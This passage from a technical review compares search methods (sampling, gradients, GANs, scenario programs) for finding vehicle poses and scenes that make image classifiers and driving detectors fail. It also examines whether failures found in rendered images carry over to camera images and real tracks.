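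The comparison of search methods used a harder task. Each search had to make the classifier give one particular wrong answer, chosen from the 50 wrong answers that random poses had produced most often for that object. Every search started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 iterations.

| Search | Next pose | Target reached | Confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A new random pose at the most promising distances | 78% | 0.29 |
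| Finite differences | A step along a slope measured by shifting each parameter slightly both ways | 92% | 0.41 |
| Analytic gradients | A step along the gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Analytic gradients probably did poorly because of the renderer used, the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, rather than because of a problem with gradients in general. This renderer only approximates the gradients at an object's outline, and Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients surprisingly noisy. They also warn that its results are not directly comparable with those of the other two methods, because the lighting and the treatment of the meshes differed. A renderer with correct gradients at visibility edges might have done much better.

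Finite differences outperformed random search partly because it used more images. The program stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, which gave it nine parameters, so it needed 18 renderings to estimate each gradient, or 1,800 over 100 iterations. If the random search rendered one image per iteration, it used only 100, and giving it as many images might close some of the gap. The ordinary renderer was several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one, so the extra images took little time to render.

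The starting point also matters. When Alcorn and colleagues plotted the classifier's answers against pitch and roll, the correct answers formed small, isolated regions, so the slope at one pose is a poor guide to poses further away. The successful finite-difference search therefore used random sampling to choose a neighbourhood, then followed the slope from there.

### What this means for cars that stay upright

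Almost none of those random poses could occur in normal traffic. If pitch and roll are both drawn from the full circle, an object has about a 1 in 650 chance of being within 5 degrees of upright in both, counting cases where half-turns in pitch and roll put it back on its wheels. Many of these upright objects are still above or below any plausible road. The 97% mostly reflects cars on their roofs, on their noses or very close to the camera.

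Alcorn and colleagues also ran a test closer to traffic conditions, in which they kept each object upright and rendered it at 12 headings and three distances. Inception-v3 recognised 83.2% of these images. The YOLOv3 detector was correct on 93.8% of the images of the 13 objects that its classes covered and on which it performed well. Six of the 13 are road vehicles, and the published counts for those total 214 correct images out of 216.

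These scores are somewhat inflated because Alcorn and colleagues had used the same views to choose the objects. They also checked only YOLOv3's labels, not how well its boxes fit. Headings 30 degrees apart can easily miss a narrow range in which a detector fails. But the gap between these scores and 3.09% is far too large for these limitations to explain.

Tilted objects also affect a test that makes one change to a pose at a time. When Inception-v3 classified a pose correctly, changing the yaw to a random angle caused an error 69% of the time, and the smallest yaw change that caused an error was typically about 10 degrees. Many of these poses were already tilted. For upright objects, where only yaw varies, the error rate was about 17%.

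Alcorn and colleagues then tested other models on the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of them, and two other classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, failed on more than 99%. These rates suggest a shared weakness only if they are well above the models' failure rates on random poses. The paper gives that comparison for AlexNet, which misclassified 99.9% of the poses selected on Inception-v3 and 99.67% of all random poses of the same objects, so the selection made hardly any difference.

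The only comparison for YOLOv3 is its failure rate of about 19% on poses that Inception-v3 recognised. So poses that are hard for the classifier are also hard for the detector, probably because both learned from photographs of upright objects. This is consistent with the weak transfer from SqueezeDet to YOLOv3 in the detector experiment, because the cars there stayed upright and moved very little.

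### Five gradient steps or five samples

Jain and colleagues compared gradients and sampling more directly, using VGG-16, another image classifier. Their 3,670 test images show objects from 12 classes, including cars and buses, rendered from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. The gradient searches took five steps and changed the mesh and the viewing angle. The sampling methods changed only the viewing angle. They rendered five versions of each image and, if any misled the classifier, kept the one for which the classifier was most confident in a wrong answer.

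One sampling method draws angles at random. The other uses a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that covers a range more evenly than random draws do. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, so a lower number means a more effective search.

| Search | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| Gradient, Carlini-Wagner rule | 0.485 | 0.697 |
| Gradient, sign steps | 0.529 | 0.468 |
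| Gradient, projected steps | 0.657 | 0.612 |
| Random, up to 43 degrees | 0.582 | 0.520 |
| Random, up to 17 degrees | 0.830 | 0.749 |
| Halton, up to 43 degrees | 0.274 | 0.383 |
| Halton, up to 17 degrees | 0.757 | 0.793 |

Wide Halton sampling reduced both networks' performance the most. The paper's text describes sign steps as the most effective method on ResNet-50, but its table contradicts this.

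The gradient methods had an advantage in this table because they could also deform the object. When they changed only the viewing angle, VGG-16's accuracy was 0.543 with the Carlini-Wagner rule, 0.615 with sign steps and 0.741 with projected steps. Wide random sampling reduced accuracy to 0.582, lower than two of the three gradient methods.

The wide range is also the fair one to compare with sign steps, because five steps of 0.15 radians can change an angle by at most 0.75 radians (43 degrees), which is the limit of the wide range. With the same limit and the same number of images, following the gradient did slightly worse than choosing angles at random.

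Jain and colleagues call sampling "sample inefficient" because it needs five images to find one counterexample. But a five-step gradient search also renders five images, and it computes a gradient for each. With Redner, the renderer in this experiment, a sampler could render 50 to 100 more images in the time it takes to compute five gradients.

The number of images per failure can be estimated too. Suppose every sampled image misleads VGG-16 with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The classifier survives all five with probability $(1-p)^5$, so for wide Halton sampling

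$$(1-p)^5 = 0.274 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.23 .$$

Sampling needed about four images per failure, or fewer if some objects are easier to recognise than others, because the average $p$ is then higher. The best gradient search used five images per object and misled VGG-16 on 51.5% of the objects. That is about ten images per failure, so sampling was more efficient by this count.

Random and Halton sampling covered the same range with the same number of images, yet VGG-16 scored 0.582 on one and 0.274 on the other. Halton's more even spacing should help a little, but a 31-point gap is hard to explain. On ResNet-50 the gap is 14 points, and in the narrow range random sampling does better. The paper uses the same words, including "Halton", to describe both procedures, so at least one description is wrong. It is safer to rely on the random sampling results, which roughly matched those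 of the gradient methods with less computation.

The claim that gradients produce better training data also lacks a proper test. Jain and colleagues define a measure called information worth. It is high when the images a classifier assigns to one class actually come from many classes, and it gives less weight to unrealistic images. On VGG-16, wide Halton sampling scored 1.11 and the best gradient method scored 0.96. Retraining on gradient images did help. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner search again on the retrained classifier, its accuracy was 0.879, compared with 0.483 before. But they did not retrain a classifier on sampled images, so these results don't show which kind works better.

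Jain and colleagues do not compare individual images, but the results for each class suggest that gradient searches and wide sampling found the same failures. Both brought VGG-16's accuracy on buses and skateboards to almost zero, while accuracy on airplanes and helmets stayed relatively high under both. The size of the effect differed for cars, with an accuracy of 0.353 after the best gradient search and 0.017 after wide Halton sampling.

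### Learning a distribution of failing scenes

Unlike random sampling, *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2018) uses earlier results to propose new failures, but it still needs no gradient from the renderer or the detector. It places one object in the middle of an urban scene and varies eight parameters, including the camera's distance and angles and the direction of the light. Moving the camera around a parked car changes the detector's view much as turning the car would, except that the background also changes.

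The method works as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 random settings of the eight parameters for one class of object, render each, and record YOLOv3's confidence in the correct class.
2. Keep the 100 settings with the lowest confidence. Call this set $S$.
3. Train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on $S$. One network, the generator $G$, turns random numbers $z$ into new settings. A second, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell these from the settings in $S$.
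4. Render 250 new settings from the generator and count those in which YOLOv3's confidence is 0.3 or less.

The two networks train against each other on the objective

$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim S}\big[\log D(\mu)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The discriminator raises this quantity by recognising the generator's settings, and the generator lowers it by producing settings that resemble the known failures. In an optional second round, which they call boosting, Hamdi and colleagues add generated settings to the pool, pick the worst 100 again and train a new GAN.

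| Source of the test scenes | Scenes in which YOLOv3 fails, average over 12 classes |
|---|---|
| Random settings | 45.7% |
| Best mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to $S$ | 49.0% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 56.1% |
| GAN | 74.5% |
| GAN with boosting | 80.5% |

Bayesian optimisation fits a model that predicts the confidence for untested settings and uses its predictions to choose the next one to try. It ran for 10,000 steps. Because each step depends on the previous ones, it is harder to spread across many computers than random sampling.

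The GAN clearly learned something about where YOLOv3 fails, but a tester may not need it. Random settings already produced a failure in almost every second image, so finding one takes two or three attempts. The 20,000 images from step 1 must already contain thousands of failures before any training begins. The GAN is useful when the tester wants a reusable source of severe failures or wants to see what they have in common.

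Hamdi and colleagues used it to diagnose YOLOv3's failures. The detector tended to fail when the camera looked down at an object from above its front or rear, while the object's colour mattered little. A camera behind a windscreen rarely has that view of another car, so anyone testing a driving system would first have to restrict the camera height, which might make the failure rate much lower.

A simpler method can be enough when there are fewer parameters. In a second experiment, Hamdi and colleagues varied the weather and the height and tilt of a simulated vehicle's camera. They tried Gaussian process regression, which predicts scores from nearby results. On all three tasks, every setting it proposed made the driving program fail. The GAN with boosting did equally well, while random settings caused failures in 8% to 48% of cases. Each run took about 15 minutes, so the 1,000 random runs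 that supplied the data add up to roughly 250 hours of simulation.

### Sampling from a written description

Scenic, the scene-description language that keeps cars on the road and prevents them from overlapping, lets the tester choose which scenes to sample. Before sampling, it removes parts of the map where the requirements cannot hold, which avoids generating and discarding many invalid scenes.

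Scenic alone doesn't use the detector's results to choose scenes, so the thousandth scene comes from the same distribution as the first. VerifAI, a testing toolkit from the same research group at Berkeley, adds this feedback. It takes a scene from a Scenic program, runs the simulator, and scores how well the system under test did. Its passive samplers, random and Halton, don't use the score, but its active samplers use it to choose the next scene. The cross-entropy method, for instance, divides each parameter's range into intervals and draws more often from the intervals that have produced bad scores. VerifAI also collects the failing scenes in a table so that a tester can look for patterns.

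Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, automate the search for patterns. They trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and wrote Scenic programs for four traffic situations. In one, a car stands on a striped traffic island 5 to 20 metres ahead, turned by up to 90 degrees from the direction of the ego vehicle. For each situation, they then:

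1. rendered 950 scenes and marked each as correct or incorrect;
2. searched for a short rule that separates the failures from the rest, such as "the car is closer than 9 metres";
3. added the rule to the Scenic program as a requirement;
4. rendered 500 new scenes from the changed program and counted the failures.

Step 2 was tried with two methods. A decision tree repeatedly splits all the scenes by one parameter at a time. The anchor method starts from one failing scene and looks for a few conditions under which nearly every similar scene also fails. To save rendering time, it uses a substitute model, trained on the 950 results, instead of the detector.

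| Situation | Failures at first | Best rule for failures | Failures with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 34.7% | Closer than 8.84 m, one car model, a limit on map position | 87.2% |
| One car hides another at a junction | 27.7% | Nearer car within 11.3 m, after 7:30, most kinds of weather | 44.9% |
| Three cars merge, low sun ahead | 38.3% | Before 8:00, neutral weather, limits on one car's heading and another's paint | 83.4% |
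| One car cuts in, another crosses the centre line | 10.4% | Particular models and colours | 57.3% |

The first row is more useful to a tester than a single bad pose would be, because it shows that this detector has trouble with nearby cars, the opposite of what most people would expect. The program varied the heading of the car on the traffic island over a 180-degree range, but the best rule does not include heading.

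Such a rule can be accurate and still miss most failures. The program chooses among 14 car models with equal probability, so a rule that names one model covers at most 7% of the scenes. Even if 87% of those scenes fail, they account for no more than 18% of all the failures on the traffic island. The paper gives a feature space coverage of 69% for this rule, which cannot be the share of scenes. Kim and colleagues also found that the rules for failures missed most of the scenes in their test data that the detector got wrong.

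Their definition of a failure also needs care. They call a scene correct if its F1 score is above 0.8, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

If a scene has one car and the detector finds it but adds one false box, the score is 0.67 and the scene counts as a failure. In a scene with four cars, the detector could miss one completely and still pass with 0.86. At the junction, the game also sometimes put pedestrians near the camera. The Scenic program had no control over them, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars.

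Access to the detector's internals gave only limited help. Kim and colleagues tried to improve the rules by using patterns of active neurons in SqueezeDet. The patterns helped describe scenes that the detector got right. For failures, the anchor method worked better without the patterns in three of the four situations, with failure rates of 87%, 83% and 57%, compared with 67%, 37% and 18% when it used them.

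### From one bad viewpoint to a region of them

A gradient search usually ends at a point, and one bad pose may be a freak result that disappears if the car moves by a centimetre. ViewFool, which searches over camera positions around a single object, looks for a whole distribution of bad viewpoints. In outline, it solves

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_\phi}\big[L(F(R(v)))\big] + \lambda H(p_\phi),$$

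where $v$ is a viewpoint, $p_\phi$ the distribution that the search adjusts, and $L$ the classifier's loss. The last term, the entropy $H$, rewards a broad distribution. Without it, the search would do best by shrinking the distribution onto the single worst viewpoint. With it, the viewpoints around the centre must also be bad on average, so the result says something about a region.

An objective of this form also blurs the line between gradients and sampling, because

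$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_\phi}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_\phi}\big[L\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(v)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of the renderer or the classifier. A program can draw some viewpoints, record the loss for each, and shift the distribution towards the ones with high loss. This works with any simulator, though the estimate is noisy and may need many images per step.

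A single broad distribution can still miss failures elsewhere. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for finding too little variety. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) replace ViewFool's distribution with a mixture of Gaussians, which can cover several separate regions. They alternate between finding bad viewpoints with this mixture and training the classifier on them, and report that many classifiers become considerably more robust to viewpoint. They also present a method for computing a certified radius, a range of viewpoints within which the classifier's answer provably stays the same. A search cannot give this guarantee, because it may miss failures that exist.

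Collections of unusual photographs have the same limitation. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* points out that datasets such as ObjectNet include uncommon viewpoints and poses but cannot measure a model's worst-case performance.

Adversarial poses can also mislead models that answer questions about images. *RenderBender*, a survey, describes a 2019 experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which such poses led these models to describe the scene wrongly. Today's vision-language models are much newer and learn from far more images, so the test would have to be repeated to find out whether they fail too. The survey also recommends 3DB, a tool for exploring how models respond to changes in a 3D scene. The viewpoint research above tests classifiers on single objects, whereas a driving detector has to handle several cars that partly hide each other.

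### Domain randomisation

In its plain form, domain randomisation places objects at random, even where they make no sense. Structured domain randomisation builds the scene in a sensible order. It first chooses a type of scene, such as a four-lane road, then the light and the camera, then the lanes and pavements, and finally the objects on them. Write $s$ for the type of scene, $g$ for light and camera, $c$ for lanes and pavements, and $o_j$ for the objects. The probability of a scene is then roughly

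$$p(s)\;p(g\mid s)\;p(c\mid s)\,\prod_j p(o_j\mid c).$$

This method positions each car by its lane, using a formula that does not include the detector, so it is not adversarial. Some of the scenes will still cause errors, as some would in any large random sample.

In adversarial domain randomisation, a model chooses the scene parameters and receives a reward when the detector does badly on the resulting image. The detector then trains on these images, and the cycle repeats. Since the reward is only a score, the method needs no differentiable renderer. It tends to produce objects that are partly hidden by other objects or cut off by the edge of the image. These may be useful for training, but a tester needs to add a visibility check.

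A tester can use both the structured and adversarial versions. The structured version gives a plausible baseline, and the detector's failure rate on it has a clear meaning if the distribution resembles real traffic. The failure rate on the adversarial version depends on how long the second model has trained.

### Choosing a search

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One car, three pose parameters, fast renderer | A grid or random sampling |
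| Few parameters, slow simulator, outputs only | Bayesian optimisation or another active sampler |
| Several cars or a deformable mesh, full access to the detector | Gradients from a differentiable renderer, with random starting points |
| A description of when the detector fails | Random sampling, then rule extraction or a learned distribution |
| An estimate of how often it fails | Random sampling without feedback |

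For a single car, the space is small enough to search completely. The earlier parked-car example allowed shifts of up to 0.25 metres to either side and rotations of up to 5 degrees either way. A grid with steps of 5 centimetres and 1 degree covers that range with $11 \times 11 = 121$ poses. Rendering them all gives a map of the detector's confidence that shows whether a failure is an isolated point or part of a larger region. With two cars and all three pose parameters each, the same 11 values per parameter would require about 1.8 million images.

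Finite differences need six renderings per car, which takes less compute than a gradient from Redner until the scene has two to four cars. For a mesh with 10,000 vertices, finite differences would take 60,000 renderings per step, while the differentiable renderer still needs one backward pass. A fast rasteriser with edge gradients strengthens the case for using gradients, even for a single car.

A tester who can't see inside the detector has to rely on its outputs or run a gradient search on a substitute model. Substitutes work to some extent for classifiers. The images that Jain and colleagues computed for VGG-16 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to between 0.588 and 0.716, though a sign-step search run on ResNet-50 itself lowered it to 0.468. The weak transfer from SqueezeDet to YOLOv3 suggests that substitutes may work less well for detectors.

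Random sampling is the only one of these searches that directly measures how common failures are. If 1,000 independent random scenes contain no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of scenes in the sampled distribution fail. A gradient search that finds no failures does not support such an estimate.

Sampling works poorly when failures are rare. If only one pose in 100,000 makes the detector miss a car, random sampling needs about 100,000 images to find it, whereas a gradient search might follow falling confidence to the same pose in a few dozen steps. The published comparisons mostly don't test rare failures. In Hamdi and colleagues' experiments, YOLOv3 failed on almost half of the random scenes, and in Jain and colleagues' experiments, probably at least a tenth of the random samples drawn from a wide range misled VGG-16. Alcorn and colleagues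 came closest to testing rare failures when they searched for poses that produced one particular wrong label. In that test, following measured slopes beat random search but used many more images. Failures should be rare for a good driving detector when the car may move only a little, so comparing gradients with sampling would be most useful there.

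## Do failures in rendered images also occur in camera images?

A vehicle pose that makes a detector fail in rendered images matters for driving only if the detector also fails on a photograph of the same arrangement. None of the experiments below makes exactly that comparison for a car whose pose was changed. The closest ones search recorded traffic for failures found in simulation, repeat those failures on a test track, or test objects altered in one renderer in another. The results suggest that many simulated failures persist outside the simulator, usually in a weaker form.

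### Three possible causes and four controls

When a detector misses a car that a search has moved, the cause may be the pose, a flaw in the rendered image, or the detector's unfamiliarity with rendered images.

Four controls help tell these causes apart. The table shows possible results for the parked car 20 metres ahead, using invented numbers and a detection threshold of 0.5.

| Image | Confidence in the car |
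|---|---|
| Photograph, original pose | 0.93 |
| First renderer, original pose | 0.88 |
| First renderer, random poses equally far from the original (average) | 0.80 |
| First renderer, pose found by the search | 0.42 |
| Second renderer, original pose | 0.90 |
| Second renderer, pose found by the search | 0.71 |
| Photograph, pose found by the search | 0.78 |

Rendering the scene without moving anything lowers the detector's confidence by 0.05, which measures how well the detector handles the renderer's images in general. Moving the car in a random direction lowers it by another 0.08. The remaining drop, from 0.80 to 0.42, appears only when the search chooses the direction, but the search could still be exploiting a fault in the renderer. In the second renderer, the same pose lowers the confidence by only 0.19, so most of the drop was specific to the first. Two renderers can share a fault,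 such as omitting indirect light, and only the photograph rules that out.

Write $c_R$ and $c_P$ for the confidence in the first renderer's image and in the photograph, $q_0$ for the original pose and $q^*$ for the pose found. The part of the drop that does not carry over to the camera is

$$\big[c_R(q_0)-c_R(q^*)\big]-\big[c_P(q_0)-c_P(q^*)\big] = 0.46-0.15 = 0.31 .$$

Some shrinkage is likely even with a good renderer, because the search picks the pose with the lowest score and so tends to pick one where the renderer's errors lower the score. If those errors were independent across poses, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected lowest score among 121 poses would be about 0.13 below average even if pose had no effect. Errors at neighbouring poses are usually similar, so the real bias should be smaller.

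Jain and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar images by retraining SqueezeDet on unedited re-renderings, but retraining changes the detector. To test the detector in a particular vehicle, a tester has to leave it unchanged and measure the gap between rendered and camera images instead. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) does this with KITTI photographs and their copies in Virtual KITTI 2, where the virtual camera follows the real one frame by frame. It feeds both to three fixed models, which predict a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. None is an object detector, but the same image pairs would give a baseline for one.

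The review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 105 studies of the gap between simulated and real perception, 56 of them on cameras. One compares a camera-based detector's performance on simulated and real driving footage. Such a comparison measures the average gap, and a detector can perform equally well on average in both kinds of footage while failing on different scenes in each.

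Photographing the real scene is the most laborious control. At 20 metres, a sideways error of 3 centimetres moves the car by a whole pixel, so the tester has to place both the car and the camera precisely. The test also needs a real street that matches the virtual one. It is easier to scan a real street first and search for failures in the virtual copy than to recreate a virtual street in the real world. The tester should also photograph the original pose, preferably alternating between it and the failing pose, because the daylight changes while someone moves the car.

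### What FID and LPIPS measure

Researchers often support a claim of realism with image-similarity scores. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. A program passes every image through Inception, a classifier trained on photographs, and records the values in one of its last layers. It then computes the mean $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of these values for each set:

$$\text{FID} = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

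An FID of zero means that the two sets of images have the same feature mean and covariance. Individual images have little effect on the score. Suppose there is only one feature, with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 images out of 1,000 show a car halfway inside another, which shifts the feature by 1 in those images. The FID is then about 0.00012. If a faint tint instead shifts the feature by 0.1 in all 1,000 images, the FID is 0.01, roughly 80 times as high, even though every scene is physically possible.

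FID also needs many images. The network layer it usually uses outputs 2,048 values per image, so a full-rank covariance matrix requires at least 2,049 images. A score based on 50 adversarial images would be of little use.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two individual images. It passes both through a network and measures how much the normalised features $\hat\phi$ differ at each position $(h,w)$ of each layer $l$:

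$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot\big(\hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer. The weights $w_l$ come from training on human judgements of which of two altered images looks closer to the original.

LPIPS compares images position by position, so moving a car raises it. Two photographs of the same street on different days can have a high LPIPS even though both scenes occurred. A rendering in which a car's wheels sink 10 centimetres into the road may have a very low LPIPS.

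FID and LPIPS don't account for road rules, free space or the ground, so they can't show that a scene could occur. They can show that a renderer changes an image too much when nothing has moved. Jain and colleagues' conflicting FID and LPIPS scores and the low realism rating are therefore weak evidence about whether their poses could occur.

### Looking for the failure in recorded traffic

A tester can search existing recordings for a real match to a simulated scene instead of building one. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) uses Scenic programs as search queries. The tester describes the failing scenario in Scenic, and an algorithm returns the labelled images that the program could have generated. The tester then runs the detector on them.

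One of their programs describes a car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and outside any junction. For each image, the labels give the position, heading and class of every object, and a map gives the roads. The algorithm checks the features in the order in which they depend on each other:

1. Is the ego vehicle on a road?
2. Does its heading follow the road?
3. Is the other car 4 to 10 metres ahead of it?
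4. Does the other car's heading follow the road?
5. Is the other car outside all junctions?

The algorithm turns the first four checks into equations and inequalities, and a solver determines whether they have a solution. After each check, the algorithm fixes the feature at its recorded value, which keeps the next problem small. If the image contains several cars, it tries each one as the car in the program.

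Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 images from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and compared it with three people who looked for the same five scenarios by hand.

| Scenario | Images all three people chose | Images the algorithm returned |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing a junction | 5 | 7 |
| Ego vehicle driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
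| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people agreed on. Of its 20 additional images, 12 were correct matches that the people had missed. The other 8 did not match, because the labels placed pedestrians in the junction who were on the pavement nearby. The algorithm saved human labour but not time, since it needed between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, so at least 68 minutes for all five, while the people took about an hour on average.

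Kim and colleagues did not run a detector on the matching images. Their experiment shows that a tester can find real images that match a simulated scenario, but not how often the detector fails on them.

Queries also suit broad scenarios better than single poses. No recorded car will stand in exactly the computed pose, so the tester has to allow some tolerance. Suppose that cars in the recordings are spread evenly over 50 metres of distance, 4 metres of sideways position and 20 degrees of heading. A window of 1 metre, 20 centimetres and 2 degrees then contains

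$$\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{0.2}{4}\times\frac{2}{20} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of them. A match would usually also show a different model of car in a different street and light, so a miss could have another cause. Comparing the matches with cars just outside the window would help. Labels that put pedestrians on the wrong side of a kerb may also be too coarse for a window 20 centimetres wide. The rule that SqueezeDet often fails when a car on a traffic island is closer than 8.84 metres would be much easier to check this way, because it covers a whole region of poses.

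*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to video by adding the behaviour of road users over time, such as changing lanes to pass a stationary car. The algorithm gave the right answer for 16 of 20 short clips, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, two general-purpose models from 2024. Its mistakes occurred because a separate model had labelled the vehicles' behaviour wrongly. This experiment, too, tests only the matching.

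### Repeating simulated failures on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated failures with a real vehicle. They used cameras and laser scanners to build a simulator map of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In the scenario, the automated vehicle turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, pausing briefly on the way. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before pausing and how long they pause. The VerifAI testing toolkit sorted the simulated runs into safe and unsafe, and the team repeated some of them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

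Of the test cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision with the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The smallest counts that give these percentages are 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. With only eight unsafe cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% would run from about 24% to 91%.

The result is encouraging for simulation in general but is weak evidence about poses. The test involved a moving pedestrian and the whole driving system, so the outcome also depended on prediction, planning and timing. Repeated simulations of the same test case differed because the driving software did not always behave the same way, so some of the disagreement between simulator and track could be ordinary variation. Results on a single image vary less, since a detector with fixed settings normally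 returns the same boxes for the same pixels.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports on 9,726 simulated scenarios in its main experiment, with different environmental and adversarial conditions, and a limited set of tests on a physical vehicle. Perception also got worse in the physical tests, as the researchers expected from the simulations. This agreement is weaker evidence than a case-by-case comparison would be, and the study is not specifically about pose.

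### Carrying altered objects back to the scene

A tester can also start from a real scene, build a differentiable copy of it and search in the copy. *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, 2023) does this with a NeRF, the neural scene model described earlier. It targets a network that steers directly from camera images rather than a detector. The search mainly changes the colours of inserted objects, so the results are evidence about transfer between image sources and only indirectly about pose.

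The first experiment used the simulator CARLA in place of the real world. The team trained a NeRF on 1,800 CARLA images of a junction, inserted two small cars and three fire hydrants, and used gradients to find colours that made the steering network drive the vehicle away from the centre of its lane. They then put the recoloured objects back into CARLA. They had trained the steering network on 120,000 CARLA images and 60,000 NeRF images so that it wouldn't fail merely because NeRF images look slightly different.

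The table gives the total deviation from the lane centre over each drive. The last column compares the increase in CARLA with the increase in the NeRF, both relative to the undisturbed drive in CARLA.

| Route | Undisturbed | Altered objects in the NeRF | Same objects in CARLA | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 45% |
| Right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 28% |
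| Left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 30% |

The attack lost more than half its effect on every route, but the deviation stayed well above the undisturbed level. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues attribute the loss to visual imperfections in the NeRF. Some of the loss probably also came from selecting the worst result, which tends to be less extreme when retested.

The second experiment used a small remote-controlled car on an indoor track. The undisturbed car had a total deviation of 48. In the NeRF, a computed pattern on the side of a cube raised this to 157. When a program inserted the pattern into the real camera's images as the car drove, the deviation was 248. When a monitor displayed the pattern at the same place on the track, the deviation was only 76, with a standard deviation of 48 over five attempts, though the car occasionally left the track. The monitor test was the only one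 in which a real camera filmed the pattern, and the team suspects that the display altered the pattern's colours.

An appendix describes a test that is closer to a pose search because it also moves the inserted objects. The loss changes very abruptly with their position, so the search starts from five random placements and refines each with ten gradient steps. The steering network had already been trained on earlier attacks and on objects in random poses.

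| Route | Undisturbed | Moved and recoloured, in the NeRF | Same objects in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1,248 | 1,377 | 1,194 |
| Right turn | 1,648 | 2,682 | 2,707 |
| Left turn | 1,353 | 1,523 | 1,808 |

On both turns, the full effect remained when the scenes were transferred back to CARLA, but on the straight route it disappeared. The paper concludes that changing poses as well as textures improves transfer. A plausible reason is that two renderers can reproduce an object's position exactly, but rarely its colours. However, the comparison with the first experiment is loose because the steering network and the search method also differed. On the left turn, a random search reached 1,792 in CARLA, almost the same as the search with gradients.

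UNDREAM avoids part of the problem by rendering realistic images in Unreal Engine throughout the search. Phute and colleagues point out that a pattern computed outside a simulator often stops working inside it, because the simulator's lighting and materials change how the pattern looks. With no limit on texture changes, the mAP of DETR, a widely used detector, fell from 100 to 14.3 with one attack and 15.8 with another, according to the paper's results table (the text gives 6.9). With the strictest limit tested, it fell to 45.3 and 40.2.

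UNDREAM uses images from Unreal Engine for both the search and the final test, so it does not check the result with a second renderer. It includes no camera test, and it changes only textures, so it provides no direct evidence about pose.

Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, render only one car, using a NeRF, and paste it into real photographs from nuScenes. They place the car in random poses on the ground in front of the camera and adjust its texture until detectors lose confidence in everything around it. On images not used in the search, six detectors that estimate 3D boxes lost between 43% and 61% of their mAP. The texture therefore works in many poses and against many real backgrounds.

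The pose is random here, so the experiment does not show whether some poses are harder than others. It does suggest a practical set-up for a pose search, in which everything except the inserted car comes from a camera. However, the pasting step replaces all the photograph's pixels inside the car's outline, so the car casts no shadow and covers even objects closer to the camera. The pasted car may lower the score just by hiding other vehicles, so a tester would need to paste the same car with ordinary paint as a control.

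### Moving cars in reconstructed streets

Newer methods reconstruct an entire street from a recorded drive and let the user edit it. *Real2Sim* (2026) applies Gaussian splatting to two sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from automated vehicles. It models vehicles separately from the background, so a program can move one car without changing the rest of the street. It renders about 29 images per second, so testing all 121 poses in the earlier grid would take about four seconds, plus the time for the detector.

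Such a street has real buildings, trees and road markings, and its colours include the actual daylight. This should reduce the number of failures caused only by unfamiliar-looking images. *Real2Sim* reports that its images closely match the photographs and reproduce shadows accurately. But for the first sequence, the compared images come from frames used to build the model, and the vehicles are in their recorded positions. The comparison is in effect the control in which nothing moves, whereas a pose search needs accurate images after a car has moved, which is harder.

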